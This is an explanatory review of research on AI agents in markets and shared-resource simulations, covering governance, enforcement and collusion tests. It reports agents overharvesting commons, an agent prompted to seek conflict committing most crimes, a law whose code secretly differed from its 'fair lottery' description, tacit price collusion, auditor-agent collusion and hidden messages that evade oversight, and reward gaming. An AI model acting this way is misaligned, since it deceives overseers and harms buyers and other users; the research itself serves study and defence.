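An advantage for one user may disappear, or start to harm others, once everyone has it. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) analyse the economics of these wider effects. They expect the clearest gains in markets where firms profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't match their usage. Agents could also bargain more patiently than people, for example by starting to negotiate a holiday rental 18 months ahead and keeping many negotiations open at once.

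Congestion is a serious drawback. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs. If each writes two careful applications, employers receive 20 per job on average. If each person's agent applies for all ten, employers receive 100 per job. They have five times as much to read to fill the same ten jobs, and they can no longer treat an application as a sign of particular interest. Some of the transaction costs that Krier wants to eliminate are therefore useful.

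Charging a fee can restore the missing cost, as with the fee on extra computing capacity in the earlier example of ten agents. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that lets websites charge AI agents for collecting their pages. They expect other platforms to charge for posts or listings, which would hurt poorer users most unless everyone received a free allowance.

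Sellers will also adapt. Price differences between sellers persisted after the internet made comparison easy, although many economists had expected them to disappear. Firms may respond to agents by making prices more confusing. They may also use what agents reveal to charge each customer as much as possible. If your agent tells a hotel that you would pay $150 for a $100 room, the hotel has a strong reason to ask for $150. A good agent would keep that private, which brings back the problem of hidden valuations.

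Who owns an agent affects whose interests it serves. A "bring-your-own" agent works for its user across many sites, though platforms may restrict its access. A "bowling-shoe" agent comes from the platform, like shoes rented at a bowling alley. It is convenient and has better access to the platform's data, but may steer users towards whatever earns the platform most. A designer who wants agents to be faithful to users should therefore let users bring their own and give those agents the same access as the platform's.

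Shahidi and colleagues also see an opportunity to use better market rules that were previously impractical. One is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each job applicant applies to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This repeats until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. The final matches leave no applicant and employer who would both prefer each other to what they got, and applicants can't gain by lying about their preferences.

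The method needs each person to rank many options, which is too much work for most people but easy for an agent. However, its guarantees apply to the rankings the agents submit. If those are as unreliable as the ones in *Project Swap*, the result could be stable according to the rankings and still leave many people with jobs they don't want. Shahidi and colleagues write that whether agents will improve welfare overall is still an empirical question.

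### Sandbox economies

Designers who worry about these effects can give agents a separate market. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, describes such markets as sandbox economies. One example is a test market that a regulator deliberately creates and seals off almost completely from the human economy. Another could emerge by accident and stay fairly separate for a while if agents and people found it hard to pay each other. But a completely sealed economy would be useless to people, so a designer has to choose what may cross the boundary and how fast.

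The main reason to limit permeability is the risk of a crash like the "flash crash" of 2010. High-frequency trading programs react to market signals within fractions of a second, so one program's sales can trigger sales by others before anyone can intervene. Suppose ten agents hold the same asset. The first sells if the price has fallen by 1%, the second if it has fallen by 2%, and so on up to 10%. Each sale lowers the price by 1.5 percentage points. An initial fall of 1% makes the first agent sell, which takes the fall to 2.5% and makes the second sell. All ten end up selling, and the price falls by 16% in total. If each sale lowered the price by only 0.5 points, the fall would stop at 1.5% because the second agent would never sell.

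A rule that pauses trading after a 5% fall would stop the first cascade after three sales. Stock exchanges use similar rules. Agents running on the same model may be especially prone to cascades, because they may all decide to sell at the same price.

An agent currency could stop such a crash from spreading. Agents would pay one another in tokens, and the operator would control how quickly people could exchange tokens for ordinary money. If the tokens lost most of their value within an hour, the losses wouldn't reach shops and banks immediately, and people would have time to respond. The protection weakens as tokens become easier to exchange or as more of the economy depends on them.

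Tokens would also let a designer give everyone equal purchasing power. Tomašev and colleagues borrow this idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people with equal budgets bidding for resources. The result should pass an "envy test", meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover tokens to their own. At the clinic, each patient might get 100 tokens a year. One patient's agent pays 70 for Monday morning and keeps 30, while another's pays 20 for Thursday and keeps 80. The result passes if neither patient would swap their appointment and leftover tokens for the other's.

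Equal budgets would remove the advantage of wealth, but stronger agents could still bid more cleverly. Anyone who registered twice would get twice the budget, so the operator would need some proof that each account belongs to a different person. Equal budgets also ignore differences in need, since someone with a chronic illness might need ten appointments a year but would get the same 100 tokens as a healthy patient who needs one. The clinic should therefore have doctors assign urgent appointments, and use tokens only where patients' needs are similar, such as in choosing a convenient time for a routine check-up.

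The most ambitious design is a "mission economy", which rewards agents for progress towards a public goal such as ending plastic pollution. The term comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato. Payments would go back through the chain of contributing agents, so if one agent solved a problem with data from a second, both would be paid. This could coordinate far more work than one organisation could direct.

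Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that mission-oriented policies for people have yet to deliver in many areas. Critics object that these policies oversimplify complex problems, rely too much on control from the top, involve too few of the people affected, favour particular industries and cause unintended harm. Agents could make the unintended harm worse, because they may find ways to earn a reward without serving its purpose. If a market paid for every tonne of plastic that agents removed from the sea, someone might dump plastic in order to be paid for collecting it again.

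## Setting rules among agents and enforcing them

A market that pays agents to collect plastic from the sea needs a rule against claiming payment for plastic dumped there on purpose. The operator could prevent violations by having the payment system reject any plastic without a verified origin, or deter them by sending inspectors to find dumpers and fine them. It could also revise the rule and pay for cleaner water instead of tonnes collected.

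| Method | What someone has to observe | Whose identity matters | What authority it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | The action, before it takes effect | The agent's, if limits differ between agents | Control of the point where actions take effect |
| Deterrence | The violation, after it happens | The offender's, which has to last until the penalty | Power to take away something the offender values |
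| Revision | How the rule affects the whole group | Everyone entitled to a say, so that nobody votes twice | Power to change rules that bind others |

The choice also depends on the rule. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulated fishery whose norms come from the UN's code of conduct for responsible fishing. Software can enforce a limit on catches by comparing two numbers. It can enforce honest reporting only if it has data on the true catch, and "respect for shared resources" is too vague for it to check.

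### Sharing a lake

The ten agents that shared computing capacity in the earlier example chose only once. Many real resources grow back, so users who take too much also lose future income. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim to test whether language-model agents could manage such a resource.

Five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and discuss what to do next. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

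The group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, indefinitely. If each agent takes 12, the stock falls to 40 and recovers to 80, then falls to 20 and recovers to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons, but only 40 are left. Each agent ends up with 32 tons in total, whereas taking 10 a month would have given it 120 over a year.

Two other scenarios, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, used the same arithmetic. Hyland-Wood and colleagues count 43 collapses among the 45 combinations of 15 models and three scenarios. The count is strict because a combination passed only if the resource survived a full year in all five runs. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo in the fishery met that standard, though the resource survived some runs in a few other combinations.

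Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and many seem to have failed because of poor foresight. Most of the weaker ones emptied the lake in the first month. When the researchers added a sentence telling agents how much everyone could take before the stock shrank, groups survived four months longer on average. Removing the monthly discussion increased overuse by 22%. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes a related failure. In its mathematical model, even selfish users sustain a shared energy reserve if they care enough about the future, so agents that drain it also harm themselves.

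Better foresight doesn't stop an agent that tries to take more than its share. In another GovSim experiment, an agent told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less, but they had no other way to restrain it.

### Borrowing from human commons

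The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations. *Draining the Energy Commons* summarises her finding that these communities succeeded through monitoring, graduated sanctions and governance at several levels. Graduated sanctions start small and increase if the offender repeats the violation. Another of her principles is that people bound by a rule should take part in changing it.

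Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, relate their experiment to Ostrom's principles. They added elections to GovSim, usually with eight agents. In each round, four candidates proposed policies for managing the resource and the other agents elected one. The winner's policy guided the group but was not binding. Across three models, groups with elections survived 128.6% longer than groups without leaders and harvested 55.4% more in total.

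Part of that gain may come from who was in the groups. The candidates had assigned personalities that ranged from altruistic to competitive, while the leaderless groups contained only neutral agents. The groups with elections therefore also had agents that were told to care about the group. With GPT-4o, groups under a permanent leader told to care about the group harvested 221 units, compared with 179 for groups with elections, and shared them more equally. Under a permanent competitive leader, the resource barely lasted one round. Elections seem most useful as protection against a bad leader when nobody knows in advance which leader will be good.

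Agents may be less willing to punish one another. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models avoided paying to punish others and contributed less to the group than other models. Punishment is itself a social dilemma. Suppose an agent pays $2 to punish another, and the better behaviour that follows is worth $1 to each of ten agents, including the punisher. The group gains $8, but the punisher loses $1, so each agent would rather leave the punishing to someone else.

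In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Huang, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue that agents already share "artificial commons" such as computing power, databases and open-source code. They want researchers to test each model together with the institution it works in. They also warn that punishment can set off further punishment, so sanctions need to be understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. Their workshop paper sets out a research agenda and reports no new experiments.

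### Letting agents rewrite the rules

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let five agents in a GovSim fishery make binding laws. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round to survive. Agents could propose laws as short computer programs that capped catches, imposed fines, moved savings between members or expelled someone. The software ran each proposal on a copy of the simulation and showed the voters a summary of its effects. A law that won a majority applied in every later round.

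Rehm tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. When the lake could feed everyone, 30 of 40 groups (75.0%) lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving with lawmaking, compared with 21 of 40 (52.5%) without it. The difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. Still, five of the eight models succeeded in every run with laws, so collapse is no longer the usual result for capable models in an easy setting.

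Once the lake could no longer feed five agents, lawmaking raised the number of successful runs only from none to one. Agents often proposed laws to expel members, but across all settings they passed only 1.6% of those whose preview named the agents that would have to leave.

The reluctance depended heavily on how the ballot presented the choice. Rehm took one expulsion law and varied when it would take effect. Agents approved it on 8% of ballots when the preview named an agent that would leave immediately, and on 55% when the expulsion would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Most voters in the second case mentioned the expulsion when they explained their vote, so they hadn't overlooked it. Whoever designs the ballot therefore has considerable influence over which laws pass.

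Starting with a common treasury of 100 units helped groups succeed without losing members. Under severe scarcity, 11 of 40 runs with the treasury succeeded, and ten of those kept all five members. Letting agents reason longer also produced 11 successes, but all of those groups expelled members. Letting one agent pass laws on its own produced six successes.

Agents can also write laws whose code doesn't match their description. In the only successful run with ordinary voting under severe scarcity, an expulsion law was described as a "fair lottery", but its code ranked agents by how long they had been active. The law passed by three votes to two and expelled four of the five members, including its author. A designer who lets agents propose rules should test what the code does under several future conditions and show voters the results as well as the description.

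### Preventing crimes in a simulated town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared prevention with deterrence in four studies totalling 79 runs. They registered their hypotheses before each study and published every run. They disclose an interest in the results. Two of the three designed the protocol they tested, and all three designed its system of rules.

The town was modelled on an earlier simulation called Emergence World. Its ten agents worked, talked and voted for two or three simulated days, and they could also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. They all ran on the same Grok model because Grok agents had been among the most violent in Emergence World. The protocol records every action as a signed entry in a record that all parties share.

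To prevent crime, the researchers added a rule that made the software reject all four crimes. It blocked 341 attempts, and no crimes occurred in the 18 runs with this rule, which follows from the design because a rejected action can't take effect. One of the first three towns with the rule still collapsed because agents ran out of energy and died. In one run of a version that allowed a limited number of each crime, agents used up their allowance of intimidation and started punching instead. Signing every action without enforcing any rule made no clear difference to crime.

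Prevention works only for actions that software can recognise. The town's rule couldn't stop an agent from lying to a neighbour or conspiring against another agent, because both use ordinary messages. Strict controls can also get in the way of useful work. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite CaMeL, a security system that keeps untrusted data from changing what an agent does. Agents using CaMeL solved 77% of a standard set of tasks, compared with 84% without a defence. Hyland-Wood and colleagues didn't measure how much the rule hindered honest agents in their own town.

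### When punishment deters

In other runs, crimes took effect, but victims and witnesses could report them. If a report was proven, the offender lost points that affected its pay. The first attempt failed because agents could report crimes only at the police station. They reported about a tenth of the crimes, and the towns with penalties had more crime than those with no enforcement.

In the third study, agents could report crimes from anywhere and reported about a third of them. With the shared record, 92% of reports were proved, compared with 42% with witnesses alone. There were 118 crimes with the record and 154 without it, and the record did better in four of the five pairs of runs. The researchers had also told agents in the record condition that proof was certain, so this warning may explain some of the difference.

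In the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, such a system should deter a rational offender when *pF* > *G*, where *p* is the probability of proof, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain from the crime. For a gain of 10, the penalty has to exceed 10/0.42 = 23.8 with witnesses alone and 10/0.92 = 10.9 with the shared record.

Those figures assume that agents report every crime. If they report only a third, the required penalties rise to about 71 and 33. In the town, an act of intimidation earned 80 points and a proven report brought a penalty of 210. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that the expected penalty was about 69 points with the record and 34 without it. Both are below the 80 points gained, so a rational offender would have continued.

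A larger penalty might not have changed the agents' behaviour, even if it satisfied the formula. One agent, Anchor, committed 86% of the crimes in the third study and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Anchor's instructions told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. When the researchers made the points worthless in the second study, crime fell in three of six pairs of runs and rose in the other three, which suggests that the gain wasn't the main motive.

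Becker's model assumes that offenders value what a penalty takes away and change their plans to keep it. A language-model agent gets much of its motivation from its prompt. If it is prompted to seek conflict, a fine that leaves the prompt unchanged may give it no reason to stop, however large the fine is.

This evidence is narrow because it comes from one model and mostly from one troublesome agent. The other nine agents committed 11 crimes with the shared record and 28 without it, so the greater certainty of proof may have deterred some of them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite a simulation called Law in Silico, in which agents chose crime less often when they believed the punishment was more severe. Penalties may work better on agents instructed to make money, like the sellers in the simulated market that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied.

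Holding operators accountable, as Törnberg proposes, is more dependable because they can rewrite a prompt or switch an agent off. If a firm gains 10 from a violation and has a 92% chance of being fined 11, it loses slightly on average and has a reason to correct its agent. Suspending the offending agent's access also works, whether or not the threat of punishment deters the agent.

Relying on agents to report crimes also puts those agents at risk. In the third study, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported a crime. Prevention avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on reports.

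At the clinic, the booking software should refuse to let a patient hold two routine appointments at once. It can't recognise an exaggerated symptom, so a doctor would have to catch that afterwards. If many agents from the same supplier exaggerate, the clinic could suspend the supplier until it fixes the agents. Taking tokens from the patients would punish people who may not know what their agents said.

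### When the host cheats

In the first three studies, the software that ran the town was always honest. The fourth divided the agents among three organisations. In some runs, Anchor's organisation also hosted the town, so it blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. As long as the host was honest, no crimes occurred.

In five other runs, the researchers programmed the host to cheat. It let through 71 crimes by Anchor and deleted them from the log. It rejected all 42 complaints about its own agents and upheld all 55 false accusations it had arranged against innocent agents in the other organisations.

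The researchers then gave each organisation its own copy of the record. An action took effect only if every organisation other than the agent's own accepted it, and an organisation couldn't judge accusations against its own agents. The same cheating then produced no crimes and no false convictions in five runs.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that the design largely determined these results, but they couldn't predict how the agents would react. They expected the victims of the cheating host to stop reporting it or retaliate, but the victims did neither. Agents in the two honest organisations filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, even though no complaint had succeeded. No agent proposed expelling a member of the cheating organisation. A designer therefore can't rely on agents to notice that an institution has become corrupt, or to replace it.

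If shared checking requires every other organisation to approve each action, a dishonest one could block its rivals' legitimate actions and demand payment to stop. The study didn't test this, because its cheating organisation applied the rules honestly to its rivals. The agents also had no way to attack the protocol itself. Where it's otherwise convenient to have one host, as at the clinic, an independent auditor with its own copy of the log might provide much of the same protection. The auditor could detect deleted entries, but it couldn't stop a crime as it happened.

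### Blueprints for whole societies

Some researchers have designed complete sets of institutions instead of testing one rule at a time. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who argued that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue collective goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Each of these four tasks divides into the same four parts, which gives sixteen institutions. Courts, for example, help coordinate members.

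Ruan divides the sixteen institutions into 64 yes-or-no items and uses them to assess OpenClaw, a large network of independently run agents. There is public evidence that OpenClaw has at most 19% of the items, or about 12. OpenClaw has plenty of technical infrastructure but almost no active governance. Ruan recommends building the missing institutions soon, while the network is still simple enough to change.

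A checklist like this can reveal gaps a designer would otherwise overlook. But the 19% measures how closely OpenClaw resembles Parsons's picture of a society, and Ruan gives no evidence that a higher score would mean less harm. Ruan points to real failures, such as the leak of 1.5 million access tokens from Moltbook and 1,184 malicious add-ons for OpenClaw agents, but ordinary security checks might have prevented both without sixteen institutions. Parsons's theory also assumes that societies tend towards integration, while deceptive agents would look for ways around the rules. Ruan accepts this objection and calls the framework a design specification that doesn't predict how agents will behave.

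A second blueprint, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), proposes a separation of powers. Today one agent often plans a task, carries it out and judges the result. Under the proposal, one branch would set the goals and limits of a task, a second would carry it out on secure hardware, and a third would check the work before anyone could use it. Contracts on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, would enforce the division.

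The supporting evidence is a worked example of how such a system could settle payments between countries, which illustrates the design but doesn't test it. Independent tests would be especially valuable because Ruan works for the foundation behind NetX, the platform the system would run on, which has its own digital token. AgentCity, a related separation-of-powers design, also has no completed evaluation, according to Rehm.

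The town's cheating host gives some indirect support for separating powers, since it could hide crimes only because it controlled the guard, the log and the court. This is a reason to keep the judge independent of the host, but it doesn't show that a society needs the rest of Ruan's system.

Törnberg is more cautious. He proposes seven principles for designing institutions and wants researchers to compare different arrangements and refine them based on the results. To test Ruan's blueprints this way, researchers could add an independent court to some copies of a simulated society but not others, then count the violations and false convictions in each version.

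## Testing for collusion and failed coordination

Counting rule violations misses harms that no rule covers. Sellers' agents can keep prices high without breaking a rule or exchanging a message, and agents that all obey the rules can still fail their principals. A tester has to look for several kinds of failure at once, because a change that prevents one may cause another.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

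*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by how much the agents' goals agree and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. Together, the two copies failed to coordinate in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training.

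In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. For example, AI assistants might each reserve a table at every restaurant in town and later cancel all but one, leaving other diners without a table. Another example is the collapse of a shared fishery. Hammond and colleagues also cite military simulations in which models controlled eight nations. All five models tested showed some escalation, even from neutral starting conditions.

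In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete. German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and investigators later linked the algorithms to a 28% rise in margins in markets with two competitors.

More capable agents should miscoordinate less, because they communicate better and predict one another more accurately. But they are also better at pursuing selfish incentives, so conflict and collusion may get worse. A group that passes a test for collusion therefore needs to be tested again when its models improve.

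Hammond and colleagues list seven factors that can lead to these failures:

- information asymmetries, when agents know different things and may lie about them;
- network effects, when a small change in who is connected to whom changes the whole group's behaviour;
- selection pressures, when training or users' choices favour agents with harmful traits;
- destabilising dynamics, when agents react to one another in feedback loops, as in a flash crash;
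- problems of commitment and trust, when agents can't make believable promises and miss deals that would help them all;
- emergent agency, when a group develops abilities or goals that no member has;
- multi-agent security, when attackers use many agents at once or exploit the links between them.

### Telling cooperation from collusion

The skills that let agents cooperate also let them collude. To preserve the fish in a shared lake for everyone who depends on them, agents have to limit their catches, watch one another and respond when someone takes too much. Sellers in a cartel likewise limit their output, watch one another and retaliate against anyone who sells more, which raises prices for customers.

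A tester can compare the outcome with what happens when the same agents act independently, and see who gained and who lost. The agents' intentions are a poor guide, since it is hard to say whether a simple trading algorithm intends anything.

Suppose 80 of the clinic's 200 patients use agents from one supplier. When all the agents act independently, each patient has a 50% chance of getting one of the 100 appointments. The supplier's agents then book slots they don't need and pass them to one another, and together they get 70 appointments. Their patients' chance rises to 87.5%, while the other 120 patients' chance falls to 25%. If two of these agents had instead just swapped a Monday appointment for a Thursday one, both patients would have gained and nobody would have lost.

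Harm to outsiders isn't always a sign of collusion. Two small shops that share a delivery van may take business from a larger rival while giving their customers better service. So the tester has to decide in advance whose losses count. In a market, buyers' losses usually matter most, because competition is supposed to protect buyers.

Collusion can also undermine oversight, because many safety methods have one AI system criticise or check another. If an auditor approves more bad work after repeated contact with the agent that produced it, the two may be colluding. If it approves just as much bad work without any contact, correlated errors are the more likely cause, and separating the agents won't help. Agents may also hide messages in ordinary-looking communication, so a transcript with no sign of collusion doesn't prove that they acted independently.

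### How high prices can last without an agreement

Collusion is tacit when sellers keep prices high only by responding to one another's behaviour in the market. Suppose *n* equal sellers charge a high price and share a profit of 100 per period, so each earns 100/*n*. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole 100 for one period. The others then cut their prices too, and nobody makes a profit from then on.

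Let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a seller puts on the next period's profit compared with this period's. Keeping the high price is worth

(100/*n*)(1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = (100/*n*)/(1 − *δ*),

and undercutting is worth 100. The high price can last if *δ* is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five. At *δ* = 0.7, for example, keeping the price high is worth 167 to each of two sellers, so neither undercuts. It is worth only 67 to each of five, so any of them would gain by undercutting.

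Sellers also have to notice when a rival cheats. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to rivals who detect undercutting only with probability *ρ*. For the two sellers in this example, *δ* must then be at least 1/(1 + *ρ*). If a rival detects one case in four, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

High prices can last when this condition holds, but sellers may not reach them, because charging the competitive price in every period is also an equilibrium.

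### Pricing experiments

To find out which outcome AI agents reach, Keppo and colleagues had them set prices in a simulated market for up to 1,000 periods. Most of the agents ran on a mid-sized open model from DeepSeek. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, but they didn't know the demand formula and couldn't message each other. Each unit cost $1 to make. With two sellers, the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium) was $1.47, while a single owner of both products would have charged $1.92.

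Two patient agents, whose instructions set *δ* at 0.95, settled at an average price of $1.80, 22% above the competitive price. Two agents told to care only about immediate profit settled at $1.47. Prices were 10% above the competitive price when a patient agent was paired with an impatient one, and 7% above it when only one of two patient agents could see its rival's past prices. In one of the runs with 7% average markups, the informed agent noticed that its rival always charged $1.60 and undercut it at $1.55.

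Adding sellers had an uneven effect. Keppo and colleagues compare every market with the two-seller benchmark of $1.47, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added, so the last two columns of the table correct for this using their demand formula.

| Patient sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Competitive price for that number | Above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
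| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged $2.00, the price a single owner of all three products would have chosen. Four sellers took an average of 542 periods to settle on a price, and two took 195. Five sellers never settled, and their price figure is an average of the lowest final price in each run, so it may understate what buyers typically paid. With the correction, five sellers still look less collusive than two, but their prices are not close to competitive.

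The five sellers' weight of 0.95 was well above the 0.8 that the simple game requires. They probably failed to keep prices higher because they couldn't settle on a common price without talking. They often mentioned the risk of undercutting in their written reasoning.

Collusion weakened when sellers used different types of algorithm, but not when they used language models of different sizes. Pairing a language model with Q-learning, a simpler algorithm that learns from the rewards of past actions, kept prices within 2% to 8% of the benchmark. This fits the German petrol data, in which margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. Pairing the DeepSeek model with a version less than half its size left prices 21% above the benchmark, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

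Better instructions can also make collusion more stable. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, had a language model repeatedly revise two selling agents' shared strategic advice to raise profits. After three rounds, prices were more stable and each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level, although total profit barely changed. The advice also worked in markets that were not used to develop it.

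Tian's sellers both received the same advice, so the result is compatible with the finding that differences between agents can disrupt collusion. The two studies suggest that the risk of collusion is greatest when competing firms buy their agents from one supplier that tunes them for profit. Tian tested only two sellers, and it is unclear whether optimised advice could sustain collusion among five.

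### Enforced rules and a written ban

Firms can also collude by dividing up products. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied this in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms could make the same two products, and each had lower costs for one of them. The firms saw the market's history but couldn't message each other.

The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. The first had no rules against collusion, and the second added a written ban to each agent's prompt. In the third, a program monitored output and enforced public rules. It issued warnings, then imposed fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort suspended firms from the market. Firms that changed their behaviour could return to good standing.

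The researchers measured two signs of market division. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared shares of a product's output, which is 0.5 for an even split and 1 for a monopoly. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two products. The researchers compared both measures with their Nash equilibrium levels and combined the results into a score from 0 to 4, where 4 means severe collusion.

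Severe collusion occurred in 50.0% of runs without rules, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with enforced rules. Enforcement lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. Three of the combinations paired different models, and these pairs colluded about as much as pairs of identical models.

The effect of a written ban seems to depend on the setting. In the Cournot market, it raised the average score of GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60. Keppo and colleagues tried a similar instruction with the same model in five runs of their pricing market. Two patient agents charged 57% above the competitive price without the instruction and 29% below it with the instruction, barely covering their costs. One possible reason is that a seller who sets prices can easily avoid collusion by cutting them, while a Cournot firm may see concentrating on its cheaper product as ordinary efficiency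 rather than collusion.

The benefit of enforcement is harder to judge than the drop to 5.6% suggests. The program punished high concentration and specialisation, the same two signs that make up the score. Firms therefore had a direct incentive to improve their score, whether or not this helped buyers.

The score can also indicate severe collusion when buyers are better off than under ordinary competition. The experiment follows earlier work by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which firms often settled on making about 80 and 5 units of a product. This split would count as severe collusion because the firms are so specialised. But with the demand and costs reported for that work, buyers would pay 57.5, less than the 63.3 they would pay if the firms competed in the usual way (the Nash equilibrium).

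The rules also needed constant enforcement. The program imposed 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty. Total profits were 16% lower than without rules, but the fines account for part of that. The experiment is good evidence that enforced rules change how two firms behave and that a written ban is unreliable. Testing whether buyers gain would require measuring prices.

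### Conventions and biases that no member shows alone

Groups can also develop preferences that tests of single agents don't reveal. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had populations of 24 agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five interactions and didn't know that it belonged to a larger group.

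The populations nevertheless agreed on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds. Some letters won far more often than others, even with models whose first choices showed no significant preference.

The bias developed through the agents' memories. In one test with only the letters M and Q, an agent that had failed to match with M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time. After failing with Q and then M, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Without a bias, the two rates would have been the same. The difference didn't appear until the third interaction, so testing only the agents' first choices would not have revealed it.

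Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models may just be reproducing what they learned about such games in training. When they showed the rules to 14 models, most identified a coordination game and recognised that repeating a successful choice was sensible. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that all the models they asked took the game to be against one partner. If every agent stuck to its first success, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree.

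The objection is strongest against the claim that agents invent conventions as people do. It doesn't explain why agents settle on particular letters or why those letters differ between models. The bias matters to a designer wherever it comes from, because agents in real use will have learned from similar data.

Group size also matters. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used words instead of letters and found that interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create a new one. When choosing between "her" and "his", populations of two models settled on "her" and those of two others on "his", although single agents had nearly identical tendencies.

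As populations grew, one word won more often, until it won every time. The population size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The researchers simulated large populations using choice probabilities taken from each model, and all agents in a population shared one model. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that above this threshold the result no longer counts as a norm, because repeated runs can't produce a different one. A designer's small trial may therefore produce varied outcomes even when the full-scale system would always produce the same one.

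A group's starting point can matter as much as its size. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed an agent the opinions of everyone else in its group and asked which of two positions it supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of positions, the probability of choosing position A closely followed

½[1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))],

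where *m* is the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B. The strength of conformity is *β*, and *h* is the model's own leaning towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1. From an even split, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time, and the group moves towards A. If 95% of the group already supports B, an agent chooses A only about 4% of the time, and the group stays with B. If the leaning towards A were stronger, at *h* = 0.3, the group would gradually return to A.

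For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the range where a group could get stuck this way. De Marzo and colleagues also found that stubborn agents could push a group into the opposite position and that the group stayed there after they left. In their main example, this took 35 stubborn agents alongside 50 ordinary ones, or about 41% of the group. They call these outcomes "misaligned", meaning only that the group would have chosen differently if it had started evenly split. Hiding the running totals would weaken the pressure to conform, and Lee and colleagues suggest delaying the release of such totals in prediction markets.

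### A test plan

At the clinic, a tester might ask whether agents from one supplier favour one another's patients. The main baseline is the same set of agents, unable to see or contact each other. A lottery for appointments is a simpler comparison. The tester should also include a group of agents instructed to favour one another, because a measure that can't detect this planted group won't detect a real one. When the number of agents changes, the baseline has to change too, as it should have in the pricing experiment.

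The trial should test the mix of models that patients are likely to have, as well as groups in which every agent runs on the same model. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that patterns of cooperation in a repeated social dilemma differed markedly between model families. Mixing models may disrupt collusion, but it can also cause miscoordination, as with the two drivers. The tester should therefore count double bookings and unused appointments as well as favouritism.

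Some runs should change the membership partway through by replacing agents, adding newcomers or switching a supplier's model. Others should begin with a harmful convention already in place, since a group that behaves well from a neutral start may still be unable to abandon a harmful convention once it is established. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that established collusion often outlasted the incentive behind it and could re-form after one partner was replaced.

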